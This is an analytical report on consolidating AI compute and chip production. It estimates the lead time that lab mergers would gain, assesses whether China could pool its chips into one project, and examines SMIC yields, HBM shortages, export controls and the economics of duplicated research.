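A lab's compute grows anyway, so a merger brings forward compute that the lab would otherwise have had later. Suppose a project has compute C₀ and would normally multiply it by g every year. After t years it has C₀ × g^t. If a merger multiplies its compute by k today, the project has jumped to the point where g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives the time it has saved, in years:

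t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

The five leading labs used a combined 6.13 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, probably the largest, used 1.74 million. If OpenAI had absorbed the other four, its compute would have grown by a factor of 3.5. Its compute had been growing fourfold a year, so the merger would have saved ln(3.5) ÷ ln(4) = 0.90 years, or about 11 months.

| Merger | k | Months gained at fourfold growth | At threefold growth | At twofold growth |
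|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI absorbs the other four | 3.5 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| OpenAI absorbs Google DeepMind | 1.9 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Meta absorbs SpaceXAI | 1.6 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SpaceXAI absorbs the other four | 10.0 | 20 | 25 | 40 |

The result is not very sensitive to errors in the chip estimates. With the other labs at their medians, it is 9.5 months at the top of OpenAI's range and 13 months at the bottom. The figure in the last row is large only because SpaceXAI starts so far behind, since the merged project would be the same size whichever lab absorbed the others.

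The growth rate matters more, and fourfold growth will be hard to sustain. Once the leading labs can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, keeping up that pace would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, according to Epoch AI, and that spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If growth slows to twofold, the same merger puts the project 22 months ahead, because it would have taken longer to reach the same computing power alone.

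The formula also counts only growth in compute. Researchers would normally find better methods during those 11 months too, and a merger does not automatically bring those forward. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is equivalent to compute growing another 2.8-fold a year, which brings the combined growth to about 11-fold a year. At that rate, a 3.5-fold increase in compute saves only ln(3.5) ÷ ln(11.3) years, or about six months. Six months is probably too low, because the merged lab would use some of its new chips for experiments and find better methods sooner. But 11 months is too high unless the merger brings methods forward by as much as it does compute.

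### Why a merged project may gain less

A lab can absorb all its rivals' computing power only once, and after that it has to buy chips like anyone else. If the merger also slowed its growth, perhaps because investors saw less reason to hurry, the gain would eventually disappear. If growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, the merged project would have 3.5 × 3^t times OpenAI's original compute after t years, while OpenAI without the merger would have had 4^t times as much. The two amounts are equal after about 4.4 years, and from then on the merged project would have less compute than OpenAI would have had alone.

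A project that absorbed its rivals' chips would also take on their customers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users. If the other labs did the same, a merged project that kept every service running would have about 3.1 million of its 6.1 million H100-equivalents for research. That is still 3.5 times OpenAI's own research compute, so the estimate of 11 months would not change. But the merged project could not give each user more compute, because its users would increase by the same factor as its chips. If it shut down its rivals' services and moved all their chips to research, research compute would rise about sixfold, which is worth 16 months by the formula, but the project would give up most of the revenue that pays for the chips.

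The fleets are not interchangeable either. At the end of 2025, about 500,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents were Amazon's Trainium2 chips on one campus in Indiana, while OpenAI ran mostly on Nvidia chips and DeepMind on Google's TPUs. A merged lab could either leave each fleet running its old software, and so remain several research programmes under one name, or rewrite its software for every type of chip. According to Alvin Wang Graylin in the Asia Society Policy Institute's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese labs already spend engineering time adapting models to domestic chips because compute is scarce.

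Each month the staff spend moving software, choosing managers and deciding whose model to continue shortens the lead by a month. A reorganisation that stopped progress for six months would cancel over half of an 11-month gain, or all of a six-month one.

### Google as a test case

At the end of 2025, Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, of which Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. Giving DeepMind all of them would have multiplied its compute by 2.5, equal to eight months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. That is most of the increase OpenAI would get by absorbing four companies, and it would not have required Google to make an acquisition.

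Google would have to turn customers away, however. About half of its AI compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to Anthropic and others. The cloud division's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, justified selling to a competitor by saying that Google is a platform company. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* argues that he had probably just gained even more control over who gets the chips. One owner can therefore hold enormous compute and still divide it between rival projects.

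DeepMind was also in trouble as an organisation. In August 2026 Google's best released model trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). The lab was losing important researchers. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, had changed roles, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, had taken charge. Three engineers interviewed for Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) thought Google was partly absorbing the lab into the rest of the company. Google disputes that DeepMind has lost its research autonomy.

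Seven weeks later Google presented Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index than its last large model and matched GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research from AI. It attributed Argon's above-trend performance to more compute and organisational investment.

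*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an index that DeepMind compiles from 92 tests to track how its models improve. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, yet about 88% of changes needed human editing. People remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

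This is some of the best recent evidence that more compute can move a lab forward quickly, though DeepMind credits both compute and organisation without separating their effects. The lab also had access to one of the world's largest fleets of chips while it was falling behind. More compute probably helped a good deal, but only once the lab was able to use it. A merger would deliver the chips when the organisation was most disordered.

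Kavukcuoglu has since given a different explanation. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he told the Financial Times that there had been no sudden change. He attributed the improvement partly to AI that helps to develop its successors, and also to investments and bets that the lab had made six or seven months earlier. That delay matters for any merger, since chips that arrive today may take half a year to contribute to a released model.

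If AI comes to do much of the research, extra compute will be worth more, because a lab that absorbed a rival's chips could run more AI researchers on them and would be less limited by the shortage of human researchers. The manager of DeepMind's work on self-improvement wrote that a turning point comes when a training team asks for a quota of Argon's time instead of raw chips.

### Enough compute in one lab

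A country that is behind has a different reason to consolidate its computing power. It may have no hope of matching its rival's total, but by consolidating it might still match the rival's best lab. Barath Harithas makes this argument about China in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. He thinks this comparison misses the point, because a lab trains a model on the chips it has, not on the country's total. He compares compute to nuclear weapons, since a country can deter a stronger rival with a smaller arsenal. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 GPUs. China had enough chips for a run of that size, and he thought that if it gathered them for one lab, it could keep up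 as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips, and possibly to a million.

His numbers are projections based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and some are inconsistent. He gives China's total as 4.6 million chips in one place and 4.8 million in another. The parts he lists, 2.69 million Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei, add up to 4.59 million, so the lower figure fits better.

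The Huawei figure may be too high. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 in 2025, less than a third of what Harithas assumes for the two years. Part of the gap could come from Huawei's stock of more than 2 million chip dies that TSMC made for companies secretly acting for Huawei.

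His comparison of speeds is weaker still. He credits five American labs with 2.21 million H100s at 4 petaflops each (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That makes 8,840 exaflops, about 30 times the 300 exaflops that China wanted from its national network by 2025. He does not state the numerical precision of either figure. An H100 performs about 1 petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 in 8-bit. It reaches 4 only in 8-bit arithmetic, using a feature that skips multiplications by zero. Chinese official totals normally use 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the American chips provide about 2,200 exaflops, or about 7 times the Chinese target instead of 30.

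The target also understates what China had. Official figures imply that China's AI computing capacity was about 780 exaflops by mid-2025, more than double the target of 300. These errors make China look weaker than it was, so correcting them helps his argument.

Counting chips overstates China's computing power, because many of its chips are slow. Huawei's Ascend 910B has only 38% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That share amounted to about 1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and any that Chinese firms rent abroad.

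A single Chinese project with all of that would have had a little less compute than Anthropic and 57% as much as OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, the lead-time formula puts the project about five months behind OpenAI in compute. With half of China's chips, it would have had fewer than SpaceXAI and been 11 months behind OpenAI. The argument holds for 2025, but only if China gathers most of its compute in one project and stops using it for other things.

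China would gain more from pooling its chips than the United States would. Blablová and Rahman describe China's AI industry as split among dozens of developers. If the largest had a tenth of the country's compute (an assumed figure), a project with half would have five times as much as that lab, a gain of 14 months. The project would mostly be catching up with the American labs, which are already large.

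Harithas himself expects the strategy to fail in the long run. He cites estimates that a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030. A country can build a cluster of 100,000 from smuggled, restricted and domestic chips, but he doubts it can gather millions this way. At that scale, pooling existing chips is no longer enough, and the contest depends on how many chips each country can produce.

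*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. If each chip counts as roughly one H100-equivalent and the trend continues, the largest single system would match China's entire late-2025 stock of AI computing power around the end of 2026. SpaceX was already aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 alone. China's stock is growing too, but China can gain from pooling it in one lab only once, and a rival that keeps growing faster will pull ahead again.

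### China's single project in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a project is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop. In it, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its leading company, the invented DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American lab. The Chinese government then nationalises AI research, brings the country's best researchers together under DeepCent, and builds a Centralized Development Zone, a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. By the end of the year, the project is using almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of the country's new chips go to the zone.

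In the scenario, China gathers half of its 12% share of the world's compute into one project, giving that project about 6% of the total. OpenAI actually had about 11% at the end of 2025, so this would not bring China level. In the scenario, China also steals the American lab's best model.

So far, the scenario's assumption about China's share of compute seems too high. If China had put half of its actual share into one project at the end of 2025, that project would have had about 2.5% of the world's compute, not the assumed 6%. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expected the world's AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, but it roughly tripled in 2025, and most of the new chips went to American companies.

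China has not publicly nationalised its labs either. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the strongest, have raised money separately, both with state-backed investors. Forkast reports that DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares in Shanghai, and a government about to merge its labs would be unlikely to encourage one of them to list on the stock market. Even without a merger, Chinese models have stayed within months of the leading American ones.

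The state has focused on centralising infrastructure. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the country's latest five-year plan, one contributor explains that the plan concentrates on cutting waste because the state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips but can coordinate the data centres. The national network described above follows that logic, and it serves many users, whereas the scenario's zone serves one. A secret project remains possible. Harithas suggests that China could disguise a large cluster's power use by placing the cluster at an aluminium smelter, and that the United States might not learn of a breakthrough until a year or two later.

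In one of the scenario's two endings, the American government also consolidates compute. It shuts down the leading projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their compute to the front-runner, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. This multiplies the front-runner's compute by 2.5, equal to eight months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. At the end of 2025, the real front-runner had about half the share the scenario assumes, and the five leading labs together had 38%. A government wanting to reach 50% would therefore also have had to take chips from cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller developers.

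## Concentrating chip production in one manufacturer

Once a lab or country has pooled its existing chips, further growth in its computing power depends on how many new ones factories make. A government could try to increase production by concentrating it in one manufacturer. Economists have measured how scale lowers the cost of chips, so this kind of consolidation has a firmer basis than most. China has gone furthest towards it, partly by choice and partly because American export controls have cut its chip designers off from foreign factories.

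### Factory costs and defects

A foundry makes advanced chips on 300 mm silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into rectangular dies. Most of its costs are for buildings and machines, which it must pay for no matter how few wafers it processes. SMIC, China's largest foundry, warned in February 2026 that expansion would raise its depreciation (the yearly charge for buildings and machines) by 30% and make it less profitable, according to MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026).

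Instead, SMIC's gross margin rose to 25.3% in the second quarter, when its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In 2023, the factories averaged 75% and the margin was 21.9%. With the same equipment, the fixed cost per wafer is 20% lower at 93.7% than at 75%. SMIC had also raised its prices, so the higher margin is not due only to fuller factories.

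Some of the dies on every wafer fail. A speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work, called the yield, is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A × D is the average number of defects per die, and the formula gives the probability that a die has none. About 90 dies of 6 cm² fit on a wafer. If a processed wafer costs $10,000 (an assumed figure), the results are:

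| Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 4–5 | $2,200 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 27 | $370 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 50 | $200 |

Cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm² lets the same factory produce eleven times as many good dies. Real yields are often higher than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

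Die size matters just as much. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those chips work, the same defect density leaves only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the yield would be 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason, since TSMC had reportedly made many of the larger ones and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. Blablová and Rahman report yields below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% for TSMC's. (The nanometre figure is the name of a manufacturing generation, and lower numbers mean denser transistors.)

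### Learning from output

Foundries reduce defects with practice, as engineers trace flaws to a particular step, correct it and check the next batch. Up to 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and experience can bring this below 10%, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). Irwin and Klenow studied 32 makers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, over seven generations of the chip between 1974 and 1992. Each time a company's accumulated experience doubled, its costs fell by 20% on average, with estimates for individual generations ranging from 10% to 27%.

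Companies also learned from each other. Irwin and Klenow measured a company's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. The fraction averaged about 0.3, so a chip that a company made itself taught it roughly three times as much as a chip that a rival made. Foreign rivals' output taught it about as much as domestic rivals' did. Rounded off, the model is

E = own output + 0.3 × others' output

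cost = constant × E^−0.32

where the exponent of −0.32 produces the 20% fall per doubling.

The model can roughly estimate how much a merger would cut costs. Suppose three manufacturers have each made the same number of chips. Each has experience equal to its own output plus 30% of the other two's, or 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 times its own output. If all three merge and share everything, their experience rises to 3 times what each had made, and costs fall by 18%. The saving would be 13% with two manufacturers and 23% with five. It can't exceed 32% however many merge, because the companies were already learning from each other.

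The merged company would also have to pass its knowledge from one factory to another. IBM's engineers in Germany and Vermont did this by regularly comparing the causes of faulty chips, and yields rose at both plants. But *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that some knowledge is specific to the plant that developed a process and is lost when the process moves. It also attributes learning to deliberate work on yields, so making more chips may not by itself lower costs.

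Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. Their data are also old and cover only memory chips. Still, an average saving of 10 to 20% from merging a few manufacturers is a reasonable starting point.

The advantage from experience may not last. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. When the 64K generation arrived, seven new companies entered the market and five left. Experience could stay useful for longer at China's SMIC, because Epoch AI expects export controls to keep it from making chips denser than the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade.

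Engineers at SMIC also learn slowly when they have to wait for finished chips to judge a change. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

### How SMIC divides its capacity

American rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and allied controls stop SMIC from buying the best lithography machines, which print the circuits. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class logic chips. Fifteen chip designers were competing for that capacity in July 2026, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

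Huawei gets the largest share of Chinese foundries' AI chip production. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected domestic foundries to supply Huawei with 800,000 to 850,000 large dies in 2026 and Cambricon, the next-largest customer, with 300,000 to 350,000. That gives Huawei about 72% of the two companies' total. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* claims that Huawei has secured 43% of SMIC's most advanced capacity for five years and Cambricon up to 11%. It names no source, and the 43% is inconsistent with its own figure of 15,000 wafers a month for Huawei out of 70,000, which is 21%.

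Estimates of the total also conflict. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put all of China's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers in February, with a target of 100,000 within two years. The gap may come partly from different definitions of "advanced", or from comparing capacity with output.

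At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, the yield formula gives about 12 good dies per wafer for dies of 700 mm², the size JP Morgan uses. Huawei's and Cambricon's dies together would then take about 8,000 wafers a month, less than half of even the lower figure. This suggests that SMIC could supply more AI dies by giving them priority over other products. It may still have no spare capacity, because the same lines also make phone processors and other chips, and smaller designers may well wait in a long queue.

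While capacity is fixed, one chip designer can get more of it only if another gets less. Cambricon wanted to produce 500,000 AI chips in 2026, which would require SMIC to rebalance its commitments to other important customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC has made such changes before, moving capacity to Chinese customers in the third quarter of 2026 because their demand was growing faster (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

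The state is also reorganising the ownership of these factories. State funds helped pay for them by taking stakes in the foundries' subsidiaries. In September 2025 SMIC announced that it would issue new shares to buy the 49% of its Beijing subsidiary, SMIC North, held by the national chip fund and Beijing investors. Hua Hong, the second-largest foundry, announced that it would buy 97.5% of Huali Micro from their common parent company and state funds.

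Neither purchase adds machines or wafers. SMIC already controlled SMIC North, and the state remains an owner because the funds are exchanging a stake in that subsidiary for a stake in the whole company. The Hua Hong deal puts two businesses under one management and could help them share knowledge about yields, though they already belonged to the same group. The SMIC deal could do more to change who gets the chips. TMTPost claims that local co-owners use their stakes to obtain capacity for favoured companies. If so, full ownership would make it easier for SMIC, or for Beijing's central planners, to overrule them.

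### The memory shortage

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as logic dies. HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies, placed beside the logic dies to supply them with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM production. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026 and regards memory as the main limit on Huawei's production.

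Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for 2026 from the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

These chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, totaling 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling estimates are speculative, but even at the extremes of its ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

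The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are also doubtful. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had begun producing an advanced type of HBM in small quantities by August, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* still reported that no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume. Without these chips, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

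No company has published how it divides Chinese HBM between designers. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which is a tenth the size of CXMT's. If the government gave Huawei all the Chinese HBM, production of this chip would rise 29%, from 240,000 to about 310,000. The extra 70,000 chips would be equivalent to only about 35,000 H100s, or 0.15% of Nvidia's output. China as a whole would gain little or nothing, because Cambricon and the other designers would lose the same amount of memory.

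Buyers and suppliers are already redistributing scarce chips. Iluvatar CoreX, a small designer, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips. A source told Reuters that Iluvatar had diverted some chips it had meant to use itself, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. This gave ByteDance more chips without increasing China's total supply.

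### Many designers behind one foundry

Chinese AI chip design is much more dispersed than manufacturing. According to ECNS, at least nine Chinese companies had won orders for more than 10,000 chips by January 2026. Moore Threads and MetaX had listed their shares in Shanghai, and Biren and Iluvatar had listed theirs in Hong Kong. Enflame had applied to list in Shanghai, and the internet company Baidu planned to list its chip business, Kunlunxin.

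Most of these companies are small next to Huawei. TMTPost reports that Biren, Moore Threads, Iluvatar and MetaX together shipped 258,000 chips in 2025, compared with 812,000 for Huawei. It doesn't explain where these numbers come from, though its Huawei figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate.

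Chen (2026) explains in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that each chip design needs its own software to run a model, with its own versions of the model's basic operations and its own methods for managing memory and dividing work between processors. The Chinese AI company SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model on 17 November 2026, and by the same day more than ten chipmakers had adapted their products to run it, including Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX.

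Chen does not estimate how much labor this work takes. As an illustration, suppose one adaptation takes five engineers one month. Ten chipmakers would then need 50 engineer-months to support a model, while a single chipmaker would need five. If 20 important models come out in a year, the repeated work amounts to 900 engineer-months, or 75 engineers working full-time. A large industry can employ that many, and some of the work may be easier the second time.

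Adapting a chip for training takes much more work. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert code written for Nvidia's chips. It also sent engineers to DeepSeek, which still could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

Dispersion also makes the software improve more slowly. Nvidia's customers push its chips to their limits and find faults, which Nvidia can then fix for everyone. Epoch AI thinks that as more Chinese labs use Ascend chips, Huawei could improve in the same way. If ten designers split the customers, each finds fewer of the faults in its own products, and fixing one company's software may not help the others. This slower improvement is probably a bigger drawback than the repeated adaptation.

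In return, customers can change suppliers more easily. A company whose model already runs on ten kinds of chip can buy whichever is available, and no designer can lock it in by making it too expensive to switch. ByteDance's order from Iluvatar shows how useful this is in a shortage. If Chinese designers agreed on common software, they could repeat less work while customers kept much of this choice. Huawei has published many software components for others to use.

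However, being able to choose among chip designers gives buyers little protection if manufacturing fails. If an accident closed SMIC's advanced lines, Huawei, Cambricon and most of the smaller designers would lose their supply at the same time. Even Kunlunxin, which had relied mainly on Samsung's foundry, is moving production to SMIC, according to TMTPost.

### Nvidia and TSMC

Outside China, Nvidia dominates AI chip design and TSMC dominates manufacturing. TSMC also makes chips for Google, Amazon and AMD, so buying from one of Nvidia's competitors does not usually reduce a customer's dependence on TSMC.

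This concentration has produced very efficient chips. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chip fits about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production. Nvidia also gets more computing from each chip through better design and software. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Scale explains only part of the gap, because TSMC can buy machines that SMIC cannot.

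Even these two companies need more than wafer production. TSMC has to join the logic dies and HBM in one package, and it plans to increase the package size from 5.5 times that of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Larger packages hold more computing power, but they have more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon. Even when the dies are finished, a shortage of packaging capacity can delay chips just as a shortage of wafers can.

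Memory limits Nvidia as well. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026. But Nvidia is reportedly considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, instead of the 1,000 originally planned, because supplies are short and costs are rising. If Nvidia bought a larger share, it could build more chips, while Google and AMD would have less memory for theirs.

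Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or war could stop production there, and TSMC's newer factory in Arizona could replace only a small part of it. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but a year without new ones would deprive AI developers of more computing power than the world had accumulated by the end of 2025. Nvidia is expected to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while all chipmakers together had sold about 20 million before that year.

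China would lose less in such a crisis, at least directly, because it has already lost legal access to TSMC for AI chips. Its own production has a similar weakness on a smaller scale, since most of it depends on SMIC.

### Chip supply as a point of control

Concentrated production gives governments leverage. The United States can restrict most of the world's AI chips by regulating a few companies, and the Dutch firm ASML makes nearly all of the most advanced lithography machines. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that these controls are working because they limit both the quality and the number of China's chips.

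His forecasts from December 2025 have held up well. Even in his most aggressive scenario, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, its 2026 output would be only about 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, and that its 2026 share will be similar to the one in his scenario, though with fewer chips.

A single export decision can add more to a country's computing power than years of domestic investment. When the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, McGuire calculated the effect of exporting 3 million of them in 2026. Because an H200 computes about as fast as an H100, those chips would provide 3.4 times the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year.

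The controls have had gaps, though. McGuire estimates that Huawei secretly obtained nearly 3 million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so this could have been enough for almost 1.5 million chips, as many as Huawei is estimated to produce in all of 2026. Buyers also had time to build up the stockpile of HBM before the restriction took effect.

Using this leverage also gives the targeted country a reason to end its dependence. Tom's Hardware describes SMIC's customers as captive, and their orders help pay for its expansion. Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June 2026 planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next year, up from 30%.

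So far the controls have deprived China of far more computing power than its new factories have supplied. Epoch AI calculates that even with very rapid growth in memory production, Huawei would make about 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with roughly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. The United States is still extending the controls. A rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for some transfers of advanced chips to data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies, which makes it harder for those companies to rent chips they cannot buy.

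### When one producer raises total output

A finished AI chip needs good dies and memory, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory ÷ memory per chip)

Packaging is a third such limit. Suppose a country has enough good dies for 1.5 million chips and enough memory for 1 million. If merging its foundries raises the yield by a fifth, it has dies for 1.8 million chips but can still finish only 1 million. If its memory makers later supply enough for 2 million, the same improvement in yield adds 300,000 chips.

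Merging foundries therefore raises total output when logic dies are the limit and the merger produces more of them, through better yields or fuller factories. SMIC has little to gain from fuller factories, because going from 93.7% to 100% of capacity would add less than 7% to its output. Better yields would help more. Raising them from 50% to TSMC's 90% would give 1.8 times as many good dies from the same wafers, and concentrating production could help SMIC get there sooner.

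Merging the designers would improve yields less, because they already use the same foundry and benefit from its general experience. But some learning is specific to each design, so making fewer designs in larger numbers could still help.

When memory limits chip production, giving more of it to one producer mostly moves chips from one company's customers to another's. It can raise total computing power only if that producer gets more computing power from each gigabyte than the others do. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's memory will fall to 65% by 2028. If Huawei received all of it instead, its output from domestic HBM would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's to about 1.5%. That increase doesn't account for the output other Chinese designers would lose.

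Separate manufacturers can even raise total output. In Irwin and Klenow's model, a newcomer that learns only from an established company's output starts with costs about 47% higher. That extra cost may be worth paying if the established company cannot get more machines. SemiAnalysis notes that some of the factories Huawei is building are not subject to export controls. Merging them with SMIC could end their access to foreign equipment, and China would then give up extra production in return for a lower cost per chip.

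A single producer also has less reason to expand. Irwin and Klenow point out that concentration lets a company keep more of the benefit of its learning, which encourages it to produce more, but also gives it the market power to restrict output and raise prices. A state owner can order SMIC to keep expanding if it accepts lower returns.

The case for concentrating China's foundries will probably become stronger as the country's memory supply improves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold. Huawei could respond by putting more logic in each chip, but it would then need more working dies from SMIC, so SMIC's yields would matter more than they did during the memory shortage.

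## Duplicated research as waste and as insurance

Merging foundries saves money mainly through better yields. Merging AI labs could also reduce duplicated research, which is work that two or more groups do separately when one group could have done it once. Rival labs keep many of their methods secret, so they each pay to solve the same problems. If five labs each spend a month finding out that an idea fails, four of those months may be wasted. A second attempt is useful, however, if the first lab gave up because of a bug in its code.

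### Why competitors can spend too much

Economists have studied duplication mostly through patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to make it takes the whole reward. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, built one of the standard models. Each firm chooses how much to spend, and spending more makes an early discovery more likely but never certain. A firm counts the whole prize it might win but ignores that part of its chance of winning comes at the expense of rivals who would have made the same discovery a little later. Each firm therefore spends more than is best for society, and too many firms may enter the race.

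Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, and a lab that spends $30 million has a 60% chance of making it. If a second lab spends the same amount and has an independent 60% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds rises from 60% to 84%, which is worth $24 million to society. If the first lab to finish receives the full value, and each is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, the second lab wins 42% of the time and expects to receive $42 million. After subtracting the $30 million it spends, the second lab expects a profit of $12 million, while society is $6 million worse off on average.

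Firms can also have too little incentive to do research. An inventor rarely keeps the full value of an invention, since customers get some of it and competitors copy the idea. Knowledge that others use without paying for it in full is called a spillover. If the winner in the example keeps only half the value, the second lab expects $21 million. It would stay out even if the research cost $22 million, although society would gain $2 million if it joined. IPdigIT's *Patent races pros and cons* (2014) explains that these opposing effects make it hard to tell whether racing firms do too much research or too little.

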